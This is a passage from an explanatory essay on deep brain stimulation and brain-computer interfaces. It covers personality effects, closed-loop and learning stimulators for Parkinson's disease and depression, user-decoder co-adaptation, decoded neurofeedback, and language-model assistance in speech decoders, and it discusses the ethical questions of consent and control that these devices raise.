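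Sham trials are a good check on whether patients felt anything, but a weaker check on how they described it, since a leading question may influence how a patient describes a real feeling. Both studies also depend on what patients reported. If a current made someone slightly more impatient and the person didn't notice, the researchers would have recorded no effect at that site.

### Personality over months and years

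Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease or a psychiatric condition can run for years, which gives personality more time to change. Doctors sometimes see an immediate effect on mood while choosing the settings. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* suggests that a sudden smile, laughter or even panic might help identify a good setting, though nobody knows how well it predicts later benefit. About two-thirds of electrode contacts have no obvious immediate effect, so a patient whose mood changes over the following weeks may have had nothing to notice when the settings were chosen.

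In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues published interviews with 29 Parkinson's patients, conducted before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved much better, but many had trouble with their marriages or work, and some said they no longer felt like themselves. The interviews could not establish that the stimulation caused these problems, because after surgery patients often cut back on medication that affects mood, and the disease continues to progress. A person who has organized their life around an illness may also feel lost when many of its symptoms suddenly go away.

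Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 other patients, who were receiving stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some felt that the treatment had made them more themselves. These patients had presumably changed a great deal, since the disorder had taken up much of their lives, but they regarded their old compulsions as foreign.

Philosophers have written about such changes far more often than researchers have measured them. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles for a 2018 paper and found very little firsthand evidence that stimulation changes personality or identity. They described the debate as a speculative bubble that might need deflating. Their review is a good reason to distrust confident claims that such changes are common, but it doesn't show that they are rare, because few studies have looked for them with suitable comparison groups.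 Researchers also disagree about what counts as a personality change. If a shy man becomes talkative when his depression lifts, some definitions treat this as a change and others as a return to his earlier personality.

Patients who feel estranged from themselves at least have a warning that something has changed. But stimulation may also change patients who still feel like themselves, as a case reported by Mariska Mantione and colleagues in 2014 suggests. A man receiving brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder became devoted to the songs of Johnny Cash, which had not interested him much before. He enjoyed them as anyone enjoys a favorite singer's music. But when the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old records, and when stimulation resumed, his enthusiasm for Cash returned. Turning a device off and on can reveal a cause that the person would not find by introspection.

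### What feels imposed and what feels like one's own

People seem most likely to disown an effect that interrupts or contradicts what they were doing, such as a hand that moves without a decision or a thought that breaks off their counting. They seem more likely to accept a feeling that fits the situation or that they can attribute to something nearby. This is an inference from a small number of patients, with exceptions such as the woman who couldn't help smiling. But it suggests that effects that are equally direct in Bublitz and Merkel's sense can differ in practice, since a person in an agreeable mood may see no reason to use the control they have. A device that changed its settings slowly, whether a doctor or an algorithm chose them, might also avoid the sudden onset that helps people notice an effect.

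None of these patients resembles Sally, who wakes up with a murderer's whole set of values. The urges and thoughts that stimulation evoked usually stopped when the current did. Most did not change the patients' other beliefs and attachments, which the patients could still use to judge the new feeling.

Epilepsy probably does not fully explain the effects. Fried and colleagues often got responses far from where the seizures started, without any epileptic activity, and Lai's veterans had no epilepsy. A harder problem is that every patient knew about the electrodes, as in the experiments on artificial touch. To learn whether people would mistake an evoked wish or mood for their own, researchers would have to get a patient's general consent and then stimulate the brain when the patient had no reason to expect it.

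## Stimulators that adjust themselves by algorithm

UCSF's *Treating Severe Depression with On-Demand Brain Stimulation* describes a patient in a depression trial, called Sarah, whose stimulator could send current into her brain up to 300 times a day. She had agreed to the treatment but could not feel the bursts. An algorithm, rather than a doctor, started each one when it detected a pattern of brain activity that went with her worst symptoms. In the mapping studies, by contrast, a researcher started the current and then asked the patient what had happened.

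### A loop with two thresholds

Closed-loop stimulators repeat the same few steps:

1. Record the voltage at an electrode in the brain.
2. Reduce the recording to a feature, such as the strength of a particular rhythm.
3. Compare that number with one or more thresholds.
4. Raise, lower or keep the current, depending on the result.
5. Start again.

*Sleep Modulation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of devices meant to improve sleep, gives the general formula from control theory, u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)). The device measures y(t) at time t, and somebody has to choose r(t), the target for that measurement. K is the rule that turns the gap between the two values into a current, and u(t) is the stimulation the device delivers.

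In Parkinson's disease, the usual feature is beta power, the strength of the brain's rhythms between 13 and 35 cycles a second. Electrodes record it in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Beta power is high when patients are slow and stiff, and it falls when medication or stimulation helps them, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*.

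The table shows part of a morning for a man with Parkinson's disease. All the numbers are invented. His stimulator starts at 2.5 milliamperes (mA) and checks beta power every ten minutes, though a real device would check far more often. It raises the current by 0.1 mA when beta power is above 30 units, lowers it by 0.1 mA when beta power is below 20, and always keeps it between 2.0 and 3.5 mA.

| Time | How he is | Beta power | What the algorithm does | New current |
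|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Stiff, before his pills start to work | 36 | Raises the current | 2.6 mA |
| 8:10 | Still stiff | 33 | Raises the current | 2.7 mA |
| 8:20 | Loosening up | 26 | Makes no change | 2.7 mA |
| 8:30 | Moving well | 17 | Lowers the current | 2.6 mA |
| 8:40 | Moving well | 15 | Lowers the current | 2.5 mA |

The gap between the thresholds keeps the device from reacting to every small change. Lowering the current matters because too much stimulation on top of medication can cause involuntary movements.

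### The same loop with a mood signal

The same algorithm could track a signal that rises when a woman is depressed instead of beta power, with every other number unchanged. The man can see whether the device is working by watching his hand or trying to button a shirt. The current may affect his mood too, but the algorithm doesn't regulate it. The woman, however, partly uses her mood to judge how her life is going, including whether the treatment suits her. If the device makes her content, she may take that as evidence that the settings are right. She still has other evidence, such as what her family tells her and whether she gets her work done.

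The signal also carries no information about why she feels bad. If her father dies and the reading goes up to 36, the algorithm raises the current just as it would at the start of a depressive episode. Bad news increases the current, so in a way the current passes Douglas's rough test of whether a process responds to reasons. But the increase is meant to cancel the effect of the news on her mood. A mood controller that worked perfectly would keep her mood about the same whatever happened to her, so the mood itself would respond less to reasons. Existing devices are much too crude to do this. The mood of someone with severe depression may also barely respond to good news already, and a device that lifted the depression could restore some of the lost response.

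### Parkinson's disease and epilepsy

Doctors call closed-loop treatment for Parkinson's disease adaptive deep brain stimulation. An early version turned the current on only when beta power was high. According to *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, patients received stimulation for less than half as long as with the conventional method. Their movement scores still improved by 50% when raters did not know which treatment they were judging, and by 66% when they did.

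*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main results of ADAPT-PD, which tested whether the method works at home over the long term. The trial enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Those who could tolerate both a single-threshold and a two-threshold mode used each for 30 days without knowing which was which. They kept diaries of their "on" time, the hours when their symptoms were under control. The main question was whether switching to adaptive stimulation greatly reduced the "on" time they had without troublesome involuntary movements. In the two-threshold mode, 91% lost less than two hours of this time a day, as did 79% in the single-threshold mode. The researchers added the two-hour cut-off for success afterward.

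The neurologist Helen Bronte-Stewart told a conference that people gained an average of 1.4 hours of "on" time a day in the two-threshold mode and 0.6 hours in the other. She also reported that 44 of 45 participants (98%) chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, gives a lower figure of 43 out of the original 68. A third of those who enrolled never reached the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too poor, so the 98% probably describes people for whom the method had already worked reasonably well. Participants also knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which could have influenced their diaries.

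*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with better blinding but only four patients, all men. The trial used a faster rhythm, gamma, which synchronizes with the stimulation pulses and shows how well medication is working. The device gave less current while the medication was active and more as it wore off (Physics World, *Adaptive deep brain stimulation reduces Parkinson's disease symptoms*). Movement and quality of life were better than with each man's best conventional settings. Oehrn told Live Science that the device halved the duration of the patients' motor symptoms (*Real-time brain stimulation slashes Parkinson's symptoms by half in trial*).

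Responsive stimulation for epilepsy has a longer record. The device detects abnormal electrical activity where a patient's seizures start and sends current to stop a seizure from developing. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* summarizes a long-term study in which patients had about 44% fewer seizures after one year and a median of about 75% fewer by the ninth. There was no untreated group to compare them with over those years, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from the device. But patients and their families can judge fairly independently whether it is helping by counting seizures, whereas a device that acts on mood has no effect that is as clear to count.

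### Sarah's treatment

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers developed Sarah's treatment. She was 36 and had been severely depressed since childhood. Drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped. The team first placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain for ten days and had her rate her symptoms 335 times. High gamma power in the amygdala coincided with her worst periods. Stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area involved in reward, improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 tests.

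Surgeons then implanted a device already used for epilepsy, with one lead recording from the amygdala and another stimulating the reward area. For two and a half months it only recorded, while the team adjusted the detector. After that, the device delivered 1 mA for six seconds whenever gamma power crossed a fixed threshold. The researchers chose bursts that Sarah could not feel, so that they would not interrupt her. At 2 mA she noticed the current, and it helped her less on some tests.

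Her score on a depression scale fell from 33 before treatment to 14 after 12 days, and several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. (The scale runs to 60, or 54 in the team's paper.) Her own rating of her depression fell from 77 to 23 by the first morning. This was unusually fast for someone who had been ill for so long. But she was one patient, the clinicians sometimes knew which stimulation she was getting, and Scangos and colleagues say they did not design the study to test whether the treatment works.

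The closed loop's contribution is also unclear. The detector found its pattern about 468 times a day on average, but the team limited treatment to 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes of current, because stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep. She reached this limit on 81% of days, so on those days she got the same total dose and only the timing depended on her brain activity. Bursts on a fixed schedule might have worked just as well.

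### Results since 2021

Depression trials need careful controls because constant stimulation has looked promising before. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, a presentation by Sarah's team (Krystal, Chang and colleagues), summarizes two controlled trials of constant stimulation. In one, 20% of patients responded to real stimulation and 14% to sham. In the other, which had 90 patients, the figures were 20% and 17%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

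In a Shanghai trial of 26 patients, half responded and 35% went into remission, according to HealthDay's *Deep brain stimulation yields improvements in refractory depression* (2025). These rates are higher than the earlier blinded results but cannot fairly be compared with them, because they come from a phase in which everyone knew they were getting stimulation. The researchers also used machine learning to analyze recordings from the patients' brains, which could help design closed-loop treatments.

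Sarah was the first participant in a larger trial called PReSiDio. Krystal and colleagues list six participants and call their evidence that the treatment may be viable "preliminary". Veeva's *Closed Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 12 people. Each gets six weeks of each condition, in random order: stimulation triggered by their own signal, stimulation triggered by a sham signal, and no stimulation. Comparing these should help separate the effect of the current from the effect of its timing. In December 2025 *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* still described the trial as ongoing.

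Other psychiatric uses are at a similarly early stage. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a January 2025 review, found five studies that had used closed-loop stimulation, each with one to five patients. Two were on obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the others on depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and binge eating. In September 2026 another review, *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, still presented Sarah's case as the landmark for depression.

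### How much AI is in the device

Most of these stimulators contain very little AI. Scangos and colleagues used machine learning to find Sarah's signal, but the implant only checked whether that signal had crossed a threshold and, if so, delivered a six-second burst of stimulation. The threshold and the burst stayed the same however she responded. The commercial devices for Parkinson's disease also follow rules that a doctor sets.

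Researchers want to replace these rules with learned models. A neural co-processor, a version of the idea that Rao described to the National Academies workshop, uses an artificial neural network to choose the stimulation. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (Bryan, Schwock and colleagues, 2025), which Rao co-wrote, explains the usual design. The system first learns a "forward model", which uses the brain's current state to predict its response to a given stimulus. A controller then uses the predictions to choose the stimulus that should bring brain activity or behavior closest to a target.

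Bryan and colleagues list three obstacles. Nobody can safely stimulate a person's brain enough times to collect the data that many AI methods need. A model that takes days to train is no use in a session that lasts an afternoon. If the controller takes too long to calculate the next stimulation, the brain will have changed before the current arrives.

Their own model handles all three fairly well. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys whose brain cells were genetically modified to respond to light. From 20 milliseconds of brain activity, it predicted the response over the next 164 milliseconds. It needed less than 20 minutes of data and five minutes of training, and each prediction took under 0.2 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor. But the model steered brain activity toward a target pattern only in simulation, which doesn't show that it could improve a person's mood.

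Hardware is probably not the main obstacle. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface*, built a small research system that runs neural networks on its own chip rather than a separate computer. The networks used earlier recordings to estimate how fast a monkey's fingertip was moving. But the team tested closed-loop stimulation with a simple rule that sent a pulse whenever the system detected a nerve cell firing, and the system responded in about 0.19 milliseconds.

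### Who chooses the target

In a mood device, the value of r(t) reflects someone's view of how a person ought to feel. Sarah had some influence over this. Her ratings defined which states counted as severe, and she preferred the site the team chose because stimulation there felt pleasant and energizing. But the researchers set the threshold, the dose and the daily limit.

A learning controller would need a more explicit target. Bryan and colleagues mention scoring rules that balance fewer symptoms against side effects and battery life. Someone has to decide how much weight each gets, and a manufacturer that pays for replacement batteries might choose differently from a patient. UCSF is also extending the method to bipolar depression (*Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*). For these patients, an unusually good mood can be the start of a manic episode,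 so a rule that simply rewarded better moods could make them ill.

Any score is also only a proxy for wellbeing. Amygdala gamma was a useful guide for Sarah, but there is little evidence that lowering it would make her better. Scangos and colleagues had recordings from only five suitable stimulation tests. Gamma fell in the two where her symptoms improved and did not fall in the other three. An optimizer rewarded for reducing gamma might find a setting that lowered it without relieving her depression.

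The same signal may also mean different things in different people or brain regions. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports on three other patients with severe depression, whose symptoms were milder when high-frequency activity across the prefrontal cortex was higher. A controller that applied the rule from Sarah's amygdala to their prefrontal cortex could make their symptoms worse.

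Asking people how they feel avoids that problem, but a system that maximizes their ratings may choose a setting that scores well for the wrong reason. One of the veterans in the study by Lai and colleagues became euphoric at 3 volts, and such a system could have treated this as its best result. A fixed-threshold device would not find such a setting by itself, because it has only one response to give. An optimizer is more likely to find one because it searches through many responses.

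A simpler failure has already appeared in Parkinson's disease. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* followed eight people on a commercial two-threshold system. Their overall wellbeing improved on average, and six chose to keep the adaptive mode, though all eight knew which mode they were in. One difficulty in setting it up was "artifact-related maladaptation", in which the device adjusts to electrical interference as if it were a symptom. The doctors had ways to deal with this. A patient with a movement disorder also has a good chance of noticing the fault, but a patient whose mood drifted because of it might have less reason to blame the device.

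### Losing control and getting it back

Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, compare a fixed-threshold stimulator to a thermostat, which hardly anyone would call autonomous. They think a device that learns has some autonomy of its own if its engineers cannot fully predict what it will do, and worry that the user's autonomy may shrink as the device's grows.

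Kellmeyer and colleagues illustrate the choice with epilepsy. A device could treat a rising risk of seizures without telling the patient, or it could show her a traffic light that turns from green to red. With the light, she could get off her bicycle and would know more about her condition, but she would have to keep watching it and act on it. They cite structured interviews in which epilepsy patients' willingness to accept such a system depended on whether it noticeably disrupted their daily routines. Some patients might therefore prefer to leave the decisions to the device.

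A person who wants fewer interruptions may still want a say, however. Sarah's team had a good practical reason for making her bursts imperceptible, but as a result she could not connect a particular change in mood with a particular burst. A record she could look at in the evening would give her some of that information without disturbing her day.

The argument on the other side starts from the fact that someone who cannot get out of bed, or whose hand will not do what they want, has already lost a good deal of control to illness. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, distinguish the ability to act from the feeling of being the one who acts. A stimulator could let a woman with Parkinson's disease do much more but leave her feeling estranged from the device, which would increase her agency in the first sense and reduce it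 in the second.

Some philosophers see little threat in sharing control with a device. Tesink and colleagues quote Glannon's view that this is not fundamentally different from sharing control with the brain's ordinary unconscious processes. Sara Goering and colleagues think a person could come to regard the device as a supportive helper, since people often need others' help to carry out their intentions. Both comparisons seem fair for a device that does what its user wants. But someone else can change a device's settings, which they can't do with a person's unconscious processes, and the device may not be able to explain what it is doing the way a helper usually can.

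Tesink and colleagues test these ideas on an imaginary patient, X, who agrees to a self-learning stimulator for depression. Her doctors tell her that it will adapt and that it will act on the same serotonin system as her old antidepressants. After some months, the algorithm detects the start of a depressive episode and switches from that system to stimulating the brain's dopamine reward circuits. This prevents the episode, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and has less self-control.

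She had agreed to a device that adapts, but Tesink and colleagues argue that permission for adaptive treatment of depression does not cover everything the algorithm might do. They compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and decides during the operation to do a second procedure, which the patient's consent would not normally cover.

It is harder to say who has wronged X. The designer could not foresee the new stimulation pattern, and the doctor did not choose it. Tesink and colleagues therefore explore whether the device itself could infringe her rights, assuming for the sake of argument that it is a minimal moral agent. Such an agent need not be conscious or blameworthy, but many philosophers reject the assumption. Even if it is right, whether the device can infringe her rights depends on how the two are related. It can if they are separate agents, but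 not if the device has become part of her, because people ordinarily hold rights only against others. The euphoria would then be like a memory that came to mind unbidden. If they form a hybrid that sometimes acts as one agent and sometimes as two, the answer would vary by occasion, and it would be hard to tell which applied.

The single-agent view has the awkward consequence that the more deeply a device shaped someone's thoughts, the less protection that person would have against it. X's case also doesn't require treating the device as an agent. A company that sells a stimulator able to switch to a different brain circuit has chosen not to prevent the switch, even if it cannot predict when it will happen. Tesink and colleagues object that requiring a doctor's approval could be too slow when a seizure or an acute episode is starting. But a limit on which circuits the device may stimulate,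 and how strongly, would cause no delay. Sarah's implant was limited in this way to the contacts, current and burst length that her team had chosen, so it could not have done what X's device did.

Few researchers have asked users about any of this. In 2016 Kellmeyer and colleagues called for in-depth interviews in future trials, because so little was known about how closed-loop implants affect people's experience of autonomy. Chandra, Ramaprasad and Rangaswamy (2026), in *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare*, still found little attention to agency or to what acting through an interface feels like. They also want doctors to renew consent regularly, which raises Gaus's worry that the treatment may influence the patient's decision. In PReSiDio, participants spend some weeks with stimulation that follows their own brain activity and others with stimulation that does not. Researchers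 could ask them in each period, before revealing which it was, how far their moods and decisions felt like their own.

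## How interfaces that only read can change their users

A read-out interface sends no current into the brain, but it can still influence users because they see how the machine decodes their brain activity and adjust to it. Birbaumer (2024) points out in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* that the brain has no receptors for its own electrical activity, so nobody can feel whether a particular group of cells is firing. People learn to control those cells by watching a cursor or a word on a screen, and this learning can change how their brains behave.

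### What a fixed decoder teaches the brain

Much of the evidence comes from animals. In an early experiment described by Birbaumer, Eberhard Fetz gave a monkey juice or food when cells in its cortex fired more or less, and the monkey learned to control the firing. In 2009 Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena had monkeys move a cursor using only 10 to 15 cells in the motor cortex. They trained the decoder once and kept it unchanged for several weeks. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, a commentary on the study, Lebedev (2017) reports that the cells' activity changed and then settled into a stable pattern that moved the cursor accurately. The monkeys even learned to use decoders in which the researchers had randomly swapped the weights given to different cells. Sedwick (2009), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, likens the learned pattern to a memory because it was stable,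 easy to recall and resistant to interference.

However, what a brain can learn from a decoder is limited. For *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded activity at 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex of two monkeys, who used that activity to move a cursor to one of eight targets. Brain cells influence each other, so some tend to fire together while others tend to alternate. The monkeys' activity therefore included only some of the possible combinations. Sadtler and colleagues call this natural range the intrinsic manifold, which they could describe well with ten numbers instead of one for each electrode.

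Once a monkey controlled the cursor well, the researchers changed the decoder. In some sessions the monkey could regain control with combinations it already produced, for example by using an old "up" combination to move the cursor left. In other sessions it needed combinations outside its natural range. Both changes disrupted control equally at first. Within hours, the monkeys regained good control when existing combinations were enough, but they made little progress when they needed new ones. When the researchers restored the original decoder after successful learning, the monkeys briefly did worse with it, so the new decoder had changed how they responded. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that several days of practice might allow larger changes.

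People also improve with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a paralyzed man, known as T18, who types by attempting to move his fingers. His speed rose from 30 to 40 characters a minute to 110. The decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy did not change much, so most of the gain probably came from him. Such skills can last. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* describes a competitor in the Cybathlon, a contest for people who use assistive technology, who performed as well as before after more than a year without his non-invasive interface. The researchers did not have to recalibrate the decoder.

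Using an interface doesn't always reshape brain activity, though. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* reports on a woman whose activity patterns for different fingers hardly changed over weeks of use, even though she knew which fingers the decoder confused. She got feedback only after each attempt, which gave her less to learn from than a continuously responding cursor would have.

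### When the decoder learns too

Engineers could choose a good decoder and let the user do all the learning. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* finds that, in theory, this can work as well as having both adapt. But the signals from implanted electrodes change over time, and Wilson, Stein and colleagues note in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that decoders need frequent recalibration to keep working well. Engineers use the term co-adaptation when the user learns which activity the decoder responds to while the decoder is refitted to the user's activity.

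An example shows how the user and the decoder can end up dividing the work. Suppose a woman wants to move a cursor one unit to the right, so her intention is 1. Her brain turns this into activity of strength e, the user gain. The decoder multiplies the activity by d, the decoder gain, so the cursor moves e × d. At the start, e is 1 and d is 0.5, so the cursor moves only half as far as she wants.

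Both sides then learn by gradient descent, which means changing a number in small steps in whichever direction reduces the error. The error here is the squared difference between intention and output, (1 − ed)². With a learning rate of 0.05 on each side, the rules are:

- new e = e + 0.05 × 2(1 − ed)d
- new d = d + 0.05 × 2(1 − ed)e

The first step raises the user's gain e from 1 to 1.025 and the decoder's gain d from 0.5 to 0.55, so the cursor now moves about 0.56. If the steps are small and the learning rates are equal, e² − d² stays very close to its starting value of 0.75. Learning stops when ed reaches 1, so the gains end near e = 1.20 and d = 0.83, the only positive values that meet both conditions. If the rates are unequal, the same calculation works after dividing each squared gain by its learning rate.

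| Who learns | Final user gain (e) | Final decoder gain (d) | Cursor movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Both, the decoder ten times as fast | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Both equally fast | 1.20 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Both, the user ten times as fast | 1.58 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Only the user | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

The designer's choice of learning rate for the decoder therefore affects how much the woman's brain activity changes. She could not learn this by watching the cursor, because it ends up in the right place every time.

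*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) uses this kind of model but adds a penalty for effort, which grows with the gain. The penalties then determine where the two sides settle, while the learning rates mainly affect whether and how fast they get there. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared gain on each side, both gains in the example settle at about 0.95. If the factor is instead 0.05 for the user and 0.2 for the decoder, the user's gain settles at 1.34 and the decoder's at 0.67. The cursor moves 0.9 in both cases, but the user works harder in the second. The designer can set only the decoder's penalty.

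### How well the model fits real users

Real brains are far more complicated than a single gain, but some experiments suggest the same conclusion. Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022), in *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, divided 21 people among three decoders that read brain activity through the scalp. The first decoder used a fixed rule based on activity over the hand area. The second used a fixed but biologically unnatural rule, and its users tried to move a tail on the screen. The researchers refitted the third after every block of 20 trials.

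In less than two hours, users' brain activity shifted toward what the fixed decoders required, even when the rule was unnatural. Iwama and colleagues found no such shift in people who used the decoder that kept refitting itself, although their scores also improved. This matches the rows of the table where the decoder does most of the learning. But each group had only seven people, so the study could easily have missed smaller or less consistent changes.

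Madduri tested 14 people who moved a cursor with signals from their forearm muscles rather than their brains. Their estimated control strategy changed less when the decoder adapted fast, which is consistent with the model. They also performed worse with the fast decoder, perhaps because it changed too quickly for them to keep up. Raising or lowering the decoder's penalty for effort changed how hard the users worked but didn't change their performance.

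Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that these estimates describe the user and decoder together, not the user alone. A different decoder moves the cursor differently, so a user may produce different signals in response while following the same strategy. Waggoner proves that a user who adapts and one who doesn't can produce identical estimates. Madduri's participants may still have adapted, and their muscle activity did change during the trials, but researchers can't tell from the estimates alone how much the participants themselves changed. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to separate the user's adaptation from the decoder's effects.

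The researchers see this influence as an opportunity. Sam Burden, one of Madduri's supervisors, gives the example of a rehabilitation device that draws out movements a therapist would find hard to explain (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*). A patient would presumably welcome that. But a designer whose goals differ from the user's could use the same method, and the user would have little way to notice. Meta, which sells a wristband that reads muscle signals, funded part of the research.

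### Training a brain without saying what for

Users often don't know how they control an interface. Glannon (2014), in *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces*, attributes success partly to the user's conscious goals and partly to unconscious conditioning, in which rewarded brain responses become more frequent. Neurofeedback uses such conditioning deliberately. Around 1960 Joe Kamiya played people a sound or showed them a light whenever their brains produced a slow rhythm called alpha waves. They knew roughly what they were training, and they learned to control the rhythm.

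Decoded neurofeedback can train people without their knowing what they are being trained on. Kazuhisa Shibata, Takeo Watanabe and colleagues introduced it in the journal *Science* in 2011. They scanned people's brains while showing them striped patterns at three angles, and trained a decoder to recognize each angle from activity in the visual cortex. The participants then spent several days trying to enlarge a green disk by somehow changing their brain activity. The disk grew when this activity resembled the pattern for one of the angles, and larger disks earned them more money. Afterward they were better at recognizing that angle, though they had not seen it during training. They had not worked out what the disk measured, and when they had to guess the angle, they did no better than chance.

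Later experiments applied the method to fear and preference. In 2016 Ai Koizumi and colleagues taught 17 people to fear two colors by pairing them with electric shocks. The participants then earned money for brain activity that matched one of the colors, without seeing it or knowing what earned the reward. After three days they sweated less in response to that color than to the other. The same year, Shibata and other colleagues reported making people like neutral faces slightly more or less by rewarding different patterns of activity in the cingulate cortex. In a 2018 study of people afraid of animals such as snakes, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues reduced bodily signs of fear, but the participants did not clearly report feeling less afraid.

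These effects were modest, the groups were small, and everyone had agreed to spend hours in a scanner. A consumer headset records far less detail, so it probably couldn't do the same. Even so, the experiments are strong evidence against judging an interface only by the direction of its signal. During training, the participants were influenced only through a disk they saw, which makes the influence indirect by Bublitz and Merkel's definition. But they didn't know about the change, so they couldn't question it. They could have stopped trying to enlarge the disk, but they couldn't do the task and refuse its effect on them. The training also seems to fail Douglas's test, since a growing disk is no reason to like a face.

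### Words the user did not choose

Language models inside speech decoders can also produce fluent sentences that depend more on what people usually say than on what the user meant, because the decoder weighs the brain signals against how likely each word is in the sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman tries to say "I need a vest", and her brain signals favor "vest" over "rest" by 3 to 2. If the language model assigns "rest" ten times the probability of "vest" in that sentence, the combined odds favor "rest" by 20 to 3, and she sees "rest".

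Language models can make speech interfaces much more accurate. In 2021, David Moses and colleagues reported that their early system, which had a vocabulary of 50 words, got about 60% of words wrong without a language model. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, lists the system's median error rate with the model as 25.6%. The review also warns that when user and decoder adapt to each other, they can amplify bias and make it harder to tell what the system is decoding. For example, a user might start to prefer phrases that the decoder handles well, and the decoder would then be trained more on those phrases.

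A language model can also write a whole reply for the user to select. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and a Neuralink implant, uses a chatbot that listens to conversations and suggests answers. In 2025 he told *MIT Technology Review* about a friend who wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses. The chatbot suggested a bouquet of carrots, and Smith chose to send the joke, though he hadn't thought of it himself. For someone who types slowly, a suggested reply may keep a conversation going when typing one would take minutes. But the user may accept a reply that is only close to what they meant, partly because it is convenient. Experiments also indicate that AI writing suggestions can shift their users' opinions.

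AI can take over part of a movement in the same way. According to *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, a 2025 press release from the publisher Springer Nature, an AI "co-pilot" made a paralyzed participant 3.9 times better at controlling a cursor. It also let the participant move colored blocks with a robotic arm, which the participant could not do without it. The participant could see the block arrive but not how much of the path came from the AI.

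### Who users think is in control

Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people who had tried read-out interfaces for medical reasons. Most wore electrode caps, and two had implants. All eight who managed to operate a device felt that they were the ones acting. This feeling depended largely on whether the output matched what they intended. A user the researchers call Walter judged success by looking at the screen. He said that about 95% of his commands worked, and that he was still the active one when the rest went wrong.

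Some users blamed themselves for errors they could not explain. Wolfgang, another user, felt responsible because the computer "just can't help it", though he later wondered whether the recording had been poor or the computer had not had enough time. This trust in the machine could affect co-adaptation, because a user who assumes every mistake is their own will probably keep changing what they do, even when the decoder needs correcting.

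The interviews may also help explain why accepting a suggested sentence might feel like speaking. If people feel responsible for an output when it matches their intention, a good suggestion could produce the same feeling, and their intention might become clearer only when they see the words. But the interviews did not test this, since most of these users were selecting letters, movements or painting programs without a chatbot's help.

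### When convenience becomes the goal

In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (September 2026), Nagarajan named one way such help could go wrong over time. In "neuroadaptive overfitting", a system adapts to signs of short-term success, such as quick acceptance or low effort, while drifting away from what the user wants in the longer run. For Nagarajan, the term applies only if the assistance changes through repeated use, so a system that was always too pushy would not count. The harm must also come from how the system assists, not just from errors in decoding the brain.

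Suppose a speech system treats every sentence that a man accepts without correction as a success. When he is tired, he lets small mistakes pass. The system learns from those sentences and offers more like them. He communicates faster each month, but his messages sound less and less like him. Casey Harrell's device uses his ratings of sentences to select its training data, so it has a similar feedback loop, though the published results show no sign of this drift.

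Nagarajan's paper is a proposal and reports no data, but it describes a useful test. Researchers would apply several levels of assistance to the same recorded brain activity. If communication got faster with more assistance but users less often said that the words were what they meant, the assistance would be the cause of that drop. Researchers would also need to follow users over time, because overfitting is supposed to develop through repeated use.

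### Patient 6

A device that only reads the brain can change its user without learning anything new about them or writing any words. Gilbert and colleagues' *Embodiment and Estrangement* describes interviews with six people in the first human trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain monitored its activity but did not stimulate it, and a handheld device warned the person when a seizure was likely. The person then decided whether to take medication or stop what they were doing.

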